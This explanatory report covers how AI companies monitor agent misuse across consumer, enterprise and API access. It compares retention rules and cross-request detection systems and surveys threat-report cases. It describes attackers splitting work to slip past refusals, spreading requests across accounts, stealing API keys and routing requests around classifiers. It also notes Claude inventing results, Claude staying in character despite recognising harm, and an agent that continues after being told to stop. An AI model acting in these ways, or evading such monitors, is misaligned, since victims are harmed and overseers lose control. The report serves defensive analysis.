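When a security team spots a problem, it has to stop the agent and revoke its access in separate steps. Ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking the token may not stop work already under way. Context closed its consumer product after the March intrusion, but the attacker had probably taken the tokens by then. OpenAI recommends practising both steps before giving an agent broad autonomy, including a drill in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data.

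## How much of an agent's work can the model company see?

Everything an agent's model reads or writes passes through the servers that run the model, no matter who runs the computer the agent uses, so classifiers can check each request as it arrives. They can't check what happens on a builder's own machine unless the builder's program sends the result back to the model. For example, if an agent writes a script that copies a customer database, classifiers can check the script and any output the program returns, but not the copying itself.

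The surfaces differ more in what the company keeps afterwards, which determines whether it can compare one request with another.

### What stays on record

The table shows the usual arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's most capable models have had a separate rule since June 2026.

| Route to the model | What the model company keeps by default | What it can compare later |
|---|---|---|
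| Consumer account | Anthropic keeps sessions for 30 days, or five years if the user allows training; OpenAI offers no zero retention on personal plans | One person's conversations over time |
| Enterprise seat | Anthropic keeps Claude Code sessions for 30 days and applies its standard retention to chat and Cowork | Activity across the customer's staff |
| Ordinary API | Both companies generally keep prompts and outputs for 30 days | A builder's traffic, and single end users if the builder identifies them |
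| API with zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, with narrow exceptions | At Anthropic, earlier classifier results |
| Cloud reseller | Depends on the service; the reseller may hold everything | Only what the reseller passes on |

OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs for its API can contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them for longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and those who get it become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

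Some information remains even under zero data retention. Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

Zero retention is also harder to arrange for an agent than for a single request, because an agent service has to store its progress through a task. OpenAI doesn't offer it for stored conversations, uploaded files or the Agents API. Tools can also leave records elsewhere. If a law firm's agent sends a contract to another company's translation server, that company's retention rules apply to the copy.

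Amazon Bedrock used to have the strictest separation between customers and the model company. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Amazon kept data from earlier Claude models inside its own systems, and Anthropic never saw it.

### Why checking each request misses some attacks

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example of misuse that a single request doesn't reveal. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later conversation, the same person asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. A student or a system administrator might ask either question, but the two questions together could suggest an attack.

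A calculation with invented numbers shows how much linking can add. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious. An account then sends a series of mildly suspicious requests, each 1.2 times likelier to come from a malicious account than from an honest one. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds of malice by 1.2:

odds of malice after *n* requests = (1 ÷ 99,999) × 1.2ⁿ

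| Linked requests | Probability that the account is malicious | Honest accounts for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0012% | 83,000 |
| 20 | 0.04% | 2,600 |
| 40 | 1.4% | 68 |
| 60 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 80 | 96% | 0.05 |

If the company checks each request but keeps no record of it, an account stays in the first row however many requests it sends. An attacker can get a similar benefit by splitting 60 requests equally among three accounts, because each account stays at 0.04% unless the company can link them.

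The same numbers show why false alarms are so common. After 40 requests, the probability that an account is malicious has risen more than a thousandfold, but 68 of every 69 accounts with that record are still honest. After 60 requests, nearly two-thirds are still honest. The company could wait for 80 requests before acting, but the attack might be over by then.

One user's requests aren't independent evidence of intent. Someone hired to test a bank's security will send suspicious requests all day, so the fiftieth adds very little evidence to the first. A company that treated them as independent would be far too confident that the tester was a criminal.

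In this simple model, the company could keep one running score for each account without storing any text. The classifier results that Anthropic keeps under zero retention might partly serve that purpose. But in Houze's example, the evidence comes from the combination of questions, and scoring each question separately would miss it. To notice the connection, a system has to keep the text or a fairly detailed description of it.

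### Anthropic's argument for keeping 30 days of data

The 30-day retention rule came with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Businesses could not use Fable 5 with zero retention, though they could still have zero retention for older models in a separate workspace. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the company has since extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

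By default, Anthropic doesn't let its employees read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic justifies retaining data by citing attacks that develop over many requests, including espionage and data extortion campaigns. Someone using an employee's stolen API key may also send requests that look normal individually, so the company has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed. Retention could also help when an agent goes wrong without a malicious user. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, which nobody could recognise from one action alone.

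The victims of these attacks may have no relationship with the model company. A hospital can't protect itself from an attacker's agent by choosing a more careful AI vendor. That is a good reason not to leave the decision about monitoring entirely to the model company's customers.

Stored text also lets a person investigate an alarm. With numbers like those in the table, most alarms concern honest customers, and reading the conversation may be the quickest way to clear those customers.

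The argument supports keeping data for some time, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't claimed that it does. In the example above, an attacker sending one request a day would never have more than about 30 on record, which gives a probability of only 0.24%. But working that slowly would make many attacks impractical.

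### The argument against keeping it

Many businesses have legal or contractual duties that make it difficult to let another company hold their data. Lawyers handle privileged documents, banks unpublished financial information and drug companies safety reports. The rules often specify who may see this material, and the firms' own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. If Anthropic also held the data, a firm might have to notify its customers, change contracts and meet internal storage requirements.

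The change was especially disruptive for businesses that had chosen Bedrock because only Amazon would hold their data. To use Fable 5 there at launch, they had to agree to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic. InfoQ reports that a healthcare company with a US health-privacy contract covering Amazon couldn't assume the contract also covered Anthropic. A German user called the requirement "a deal breaker". Retained Bedrock data now stays in Amazon's cloud, which partly addresses this objection.

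Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, also objected to how Amazon introduced the change. Amazon released the data-sharing setting at the same time as the models, without notifying security teams in advance. Administrators could block it across their organisation, but the instructions were in a little-noticed part of the documentation. The setting also appeared in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a team watching the usual log wouldn't have seen a developer turn it on.

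Attackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. For European companies, Farris also raised the concern that US authorities could demand records from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which can cover data that American companies hold abroad.

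Agents make these records more sensitive. An agent preparing for a merger might read hundreds of emails, and the stored session could contain messages from people who have never used Claude or accepted its terms.

False alarms are also a privacy problem. If most flagged accounts belong to honest customers, reviewers will mostly be reading those customers' confidential work. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Anthropic decides what to flag and can keep flagged content for up to two years. Customers have little way to predict which legitimate work might be flagged.

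The rule also hindered independent testing. According to the same article, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to carry out its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

These objections are strongest against storage by the model company and review by its employees. Customers with zero retention had already accepted automated checks on each request, so they might also accept a system that could link requests without giving the model company its own copy of them.

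### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's concession

Anthropic knew the rule could lose it business. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It was particularly concerned about what would happen if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule, but still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

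On August 19, OpenAI took the opposite position, promising in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without giving its employees access to the text. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was already testing the system with a few customers, including Microsoft and Databricks. The Next Web reports that *The Wall Street Journal* saw the announcement as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers.

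Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, by Willing (2026), describes this as a retreat after complaints from businesses. OpenAI's announcement may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had started the work earlier and spent months on the design with eight members of an industry group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

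Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with its position a few weeks earlier that retention was essential. The arrangement was for customers' internal applications, whose users were less likely to be anonymous criminals, and Anthropic still checked individual requests. But credentials for internal applications can still be stolen, which was one of the main risks Anthropic had used to justify retention.

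Neither company extended the new privacy options to consumers. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover personal ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic designed its system for enterprises. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness may have as much reason to want privacy as a bank does, but can't negotiate special terms.

### How each system handles a suspicious pattern

Suppose a thief steals an API key from an insurance company and uses an agent to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks. The insurer has zero retention. With Private Safety Processing, this is roughly what would happen.

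1. OpenAI's existing systems check each request and response. When a classifier refers one for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the text and writes it to the insurer's own cloud storage.
2. The record stays there for 30 days, and the insurer must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the file.
3. Automated software compares related records. If the insurer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't unlock them.
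4. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity. The insurer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to take action, such as restricting the account. The insurer investigates with its own records and can choose to share some of them if it wants to appeal.

The storage details come from *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective. The system doesn't store every request. If the thief's requests were too mild for the classifier to refer and the sampling rule selected one in ten, only six of the 60 would be available to compare. In the earlier calculation, six requests would only triple the odds of malice. The system would do much better if the classifier referred most of the thief's requests, so its value depends heavily on which requests it stores.

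Anthropic's system follows a similar path but gives the customer a larger role.

1. The insurer can choose to store prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Automated software examines a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
3. If it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case. This contains no prompts or responses, and the insurer can send it to its usual security monitoring system.
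4. The insurer's security team looks up the relevant conversations and decides whether the alert is real. It then reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Who runs the safeguards can also depend on the cloud service. On Bedrock and on Claude deployments managed by Google, the cloud provider runs them and all the data stays in its systems (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

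| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can manage their own | Customer, if it turns this on | Customer, if it turns this on |
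| What the model company learns from an alert | Approved reviewers can read flagged text | Category and severity | At least what the customer reports back |
| Who investigates | Model company | Customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said Anthropic and OpenAI originally disagreed about who should hold the evidence. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position with its new system.

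In return, customers need people to review the alerts and must pay for the cloud storage, although Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the safeguards themselves are free. A bank probably already has a suitable security team, but a small company may not, and the alerts won't stop a thief if nobody reads them.

Both designs still require software to read the unencrypted text, so a promise that no employee can see it is weaker than a promise that the company has no access. One possible remedy is remote attestation, in which a computer provides cryptographic proof of the software it is running. A customer could then check that only the approved monitoring program had access. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses this approach but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining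 difficulties. After an update, for example, the customer has to decide whether to trust the new program.

### If the customer is the attacker

Sending alerts to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen its credentials or an employee is misusing the agent. The customer wants to stop the misuse and knows its staff and systems better than the model company does. It can check whether an employee was on holiday when the requests arrived, or whether a suspicious scan was part of an approved test.

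The incentives change if the customer itself is running the attack. A firm that secretly sells hacking services could use the alerts to learn which patterns the software detects, then change its methods. Its own employees would also review the evidence. If they told Anthropic that every alert was a false alarm, Anthropic would have trouble checking without seeing the text.

OpenAI is in a somewhat better position because it always receives the category and severity, and can act without the customer's agreement. It should also be able to tell from its index if records are missing, though it couldn't recover them. But a criminal's activity and an honest security tester's could have the same category and severity. OpenAI would then have to choose, on limited evidence, between tolerating a possible attack and cutting off a customer who may be legitimate.

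For severe cases, OpenAI can also use an option called Safety Retention. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, then store the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. This notice protects customers from secret surveillance, but it also gives a customer who is misusing the model time to stop or move elsewhere.

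Anthropic can withdraw its arrangement too, including in response to misuse. Its usage policy and checks on individual requests still apply to these customers. However, monitoring across requests is meant to catch customers who are careful enough to avoid those checks.

Both companies therefore depend partly on choosing the right customers in advance. They offer these arrangements only to organisations they consider eligible, and a large regulated bank is unlikely to be a front for a criminal group. Vetting is harder for builders whose products serve many other businesses. Anthropic lets some of these builders offer zero retention to their own eligible customers, under terms it has agreed with the builder, so someone has to vet those customers too.

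Keeping each customer's data separate could also hide an attack that involves several customers. If a thief used keys stolen from three insurers, each insurer might hold only a third of the evidence. Central storage would make the three accounts easier to compare. Anthropic wants to detect patterns across accounts, but it doesn't explain in its September announcement whether the software can combine different customers' records.

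### Are the new systems in use?

Both systems were in use by December 2026, though neither was available to everyone. OpenAI began phasing in Private Safety Processing for API customers on September 22. It has also published the technical white paper that critics were waiting for when they first compared the two designs.

Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to eligible customers on November 23. It covers Anthropic's own API platform and services from Amazon and Google, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Pogorelec's list of supported services doesn't include Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's finished product for organisations, although it was part of the company's September plans.

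Neither company appears to have published any detection results. Anthropic's September threat report describes an attack in which an agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next and delegated tasks to other agents. Linking requests could help detect such attacks, but this case doesn't show that the new system would have caught it. To judge either system, outsiders would need to know how many planted attacks it detects and how many honest customers it flags. They would also need results for slow attacks and attacks spread across several accounts, where the evidence is hardest to connect.

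## What misuse has been found on each surface?

Most public evidence of agent misuse comes from threat reports, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe people they have caught. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they often don't mention whether someone used an app, an enterprise seat or an API key. The reports can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but they are much less useful for comparing how often it happens on each surface.

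### Two attacks run through Claude Code

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code looked for weak points, helped break into networks, chose which data to take and analysed victims' finances to work out how much to demand. In ransom notes, the criminal asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal kept standing instructions, including a cover story about authorised security testing, in a file that Claude Code reads as it works.

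In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a second campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

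Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was 3 or 4%. But those minutes included the decision to go ahead with the attack, so people could do little of the work and still have a lot of control. Claude also made the attackers' job harder by inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work, which they then had to check.

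Security researchers outside Anthropic, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders can search for in their own records. Without them, outsiders couldn't confirm who the attackers were or how much Claude had done. Critics also pointed out that the attackers mostly used well-known hacking tools. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report but argued that the important change was Claude's ability to coordinate them. Anthropic published indicators for many of its 2026 cases, which makes parts of those accounts easier to check, but the indicators don't show how much of the work Claude did.

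These cases involve a coding agent, but neither report identifies the kind of login the attackers used, so the cases can't be assigned to one of the three surfaces.

### Malware and fake companions on the API

Malware running on a victim's computer can send requests to a model through an API, without a person typing into a chat app. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes several kinds of malware that call a model while they run. One, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental and couldn't break into a computer or network.

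APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. In the background, it queried a model for commands to collect documents and system information, then ran them without checking them.

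This malware relies on an API, so it stops getting new commands if someone disables its key. PROMPTFLUX carried its Gemini key in its code. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys, so its operators could replace a disabled key with another. PROMPTSTEAL also used Qwen, an openly published model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the hosting company Hugging Face, so Alibaba could not check the requests.

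The clearest API case of 2026 involved fraud on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of about two per second. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls and mixed their profiles in with the fake ones.

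The studio's standing instructions and requests looked much like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. No single conversation revealed the fraud, because it depended on what the studio told its customers and charged them for, which a model company can't see from its API traffic. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning did identify the harm, including when users mentioned a serious illness, but Claude still replied in character.

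### Scams, propaganda and surveillance from ordinary accounts

Some operations use an app and an API for different jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. Advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a dating agency's receptionist and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. The chatbot ran on the API and handled many conversations cheaply. On Telegram, workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to make larger payments for a series of invented tasks.

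OpenAI believes the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this estimate on what the scammers typed into its models and couldn't verify their claims. Scammers may exaggerate their results to impress a supervisor, and OpenAI can't see payments made outside its services.

Consumer accounts also appear in many reports of influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote posts blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Neither attracted much genuine engagement.

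Producing more text doesn't solve the problem of finding readers. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but the articles mostly drew little response. By contrast, four accounts that Anthropic linked to Russian state media supplied material to outlets that already had audiences, and at least some of it went on air. An API would have helped the advertising agency write even more articles, but not find readers for them.

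A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the subscriber's request, it could compile a file on someone without first checking for legal authorisation. Anthropic banned the subscriber, but the ban couldn't shut down the finished system because it ran on local computers with its own models. A consumer app's usage limits offer little protection when the agent builds software that runs elsewhere.

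### Attacks using stolen business credentials

An API key works for anyone who has a copy. A thief can sell it or run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity will appear in the model company's records as a legitimate customer's. Anthropic reports several such thefts in 2026 and says the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

In the spring, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. The activist spread requests across several keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. The campaign targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

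Other criminals, whom Anthropic suspects of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In a separate case, a Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to get keys from an AI vendor's automated testing system, then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

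Malware can also misuse an agent without stealing its key. QUIETVAULT, another program described by Google Threat Intelligence Group, looked for AI tools already installed on an infected computer and used them to search for more passwords. The requests would come from the victim's machine, under the victim's login, so the model company would have even less reason to be suspicious.

These are cases of stolen business access, mostly through API keys. Anthropic doesn't identify any of its 2026 cases as an employee misusing an enterprise account. That could be because staff use these accounts under their own names and expect their employer to check the logs, or because employers deal with misuse privately.

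### Replacing a banned account

A ban is less of a setback for someone using free consumer accounts, which are the easiest to replace. A Russian-speaking malware developer, whose activity OpenAI called ScopeCreep, used temporary email addresses to open ChatGPT accounts for single sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. An Iranian spyware developer used free Claude accounts spread across 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of this person's openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the developer split the work into small tasks in later sessions.

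Paid and API access can be easy to replace too. In Bangladesh, one person used a program and 29 Claude accounts to generate hundreds of fake news stories. The largest account networks in Anthropic's report belong to companies accused of collecting Claude's answers to train competing models. Anthropic attributes one such campaign to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

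A limit on each account's activity might catch something on that scale, but it would miss activity spread across enough accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many ordinary users send. To find such a network, a company has to notice what the accounts have in common, such as payment details or internet addresses. Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve.

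An enterprise contract is harder to replace, since the customer has a business relationship with the model company and a reputation to protect. This probably makes stealing a customer's access more attractive to criminals who couldn't get such a contract themselves.

### Hiding among a builder's customers

Intermediaries can hide the people who use them. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and similar research can help with vaccines.

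The investigation led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent their requests through computers in the US and a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic saw an intermediary and had no stored conversations to compare. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, while its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero retention. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would probably refuse went to more permissive models.

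This is a harder problem than a builder with a few bad users. OpenAI's safety identifiers depend on the builder labelling its users honestly, and this platform existed partly to conceal them. The classifier still worked because it examined the request without relying on the sender's identity. It worked less well on another relay, which had more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The proposal focused on weakening a virus, so the classifier let it through. To judge such a request, a model company would need to know more about the researcher and the laboratory, and the relay hid both.

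### Why case counts can mislead

Companies mostly find misuse where they can look for it. Suppose criminals run 100 operations on a closely monitored surface and 300 on one with little monitoring. If the company detects 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it will record 60 cases and 30 cases. The closely monitored surface will appear to have twice as much misuse as the other, though it actually had a third as much.

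The threat reports don't give enough information to correct for this. As the table shows, they often leave out how the company found a case.

| Case | Surface | How it came to light | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Claude Code | Not explained | Bans and work on a new classifier |
| State-linked espionage | Claude Code | Sustained activity triggered detection | Bans over ten days |
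| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini API | Google studied samples of the malware | Google disabled the associated assets |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Hugging Face API | Google and Ukraine's computer emergency team identified the malware | Its development continued |
| Dating apps | Claude API, through resellers | Not explained | Bans and warnings to other AI companies |
| Romance scam | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Not explained | Bans |
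| Surveillance system in Mali | Claude subscription | Not explained | Ban, but the system kept running |
| Activist's hacking campaign | Stolen API keys | Not explained | Anthropic disrupted it |
| Virus research platform | API, through intermediaries | A classifier blocked a request | Bans, but the operator returned |

Tips from outsiders also affect which cases are found. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Propaganda is public, so journalists can find it and trace it back. Someone who uses an agent to sort stolen files leaves much less for outsiders to notice. Google has an advantage because its security researchers study malware wherever it appears, so it could report on PROMPTSTEAL even though that malware didn't use a Google model.

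Each company also sees only part of an operation that uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that such operations are increasingly common. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The person later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI also learned from the person's account that the wider effort used AI models running on local computers. A model company can't monitor models run this way, so their use would rarely appear in its reports.

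A lack of cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, but Fable 5 launched only in June and few people had access to Mythos. One case gives better evidence that Fable's safeguards made a difference, although they moved some of the misuse to other models. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems. They gave up and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

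Few reports give misuse as a share of total use, and none of those discussed here gives a rate for each surface. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found and says they aren't typical. It searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it didn't report how much activity it had searched. OpenAI has said ChatGPT flags more scams than it assists, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This compares two uses of one company's models but doesn't show how common either is.

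In a fairer comparison, reviewers would apply the same standard to random samples of sessions from each surface and publish the size of each sample. The samples would still miss customers with zero data retention unless they agreed to take part, and a session run on a stolen key would count towards the key owner's surface unless someone noticed the theft.

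## When is a capability kept for vetted organisations, and do the limits hold?

A company that can't tell an attacker's request from a defender's can check who is asking instead. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their strongest cybersecurity models, giving them only to organisations whose identity and purpose they had checked. This is known as vetted access. Everyone else got versions that block much security work.

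Security is the test case because honest and criminal users ask for the same things. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a web server program asks an agent to find flaws in the code, prove that the worst one is real and write a fix. To prove it, the agent has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. An attacker would ask for the flaw and the exploit but not the fix. If the program is open source, both can supply the same files. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or a break-in.

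A classifier can't check whether the user has permission to test the system, so the company can only choose how much to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, so that someone who gets slightly past the boundary gains little. A wider margin stops more attackers and more defenders. Vetting adds evidence from outside the conversation, such as a passport, a company's registration or a testing accreditation.

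### One model, released twice

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so removing the hacking ability would probably have made the model a worse programmer too.

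Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. The company's 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also joined. Members could use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

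On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

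Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published the same day, stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public and described its safeguards as robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones. It admitted at the launch that they were stricter than ideal.

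On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. One of them, Claude Fable 5, was available to everyone. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Developers using the API have extra work, because Anthropic tells them to plan for refusals and fallback in their own software.

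Anthropic gave Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still on. Anthropic could therefore lift the safeguards on one dangerous subject for a customer and keep the others in place.

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch an attacker first.

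Anthropic kept the same split for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives one measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

### What defenders found during the head start

Anthropic's researchers had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement to find thousands of previously unknown flaws. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By April 7, the maintainers had patched both, along with a series of flaws in the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

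By June 2, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's update, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The update doesn't give the number of flaws the partners had fixed.

If software maintainers could fix 500 flaws a week, they would need 20 weeks to fix 10,000, but only nine weeks passed between the preview and Fable 5. The safeguards on Fable 5 should have extended the maintainers' head start, since an attacker couldn't simply sign up and use the model's hacking abilities. But a longer delay does little good if repairs don't keep up with discoveries.

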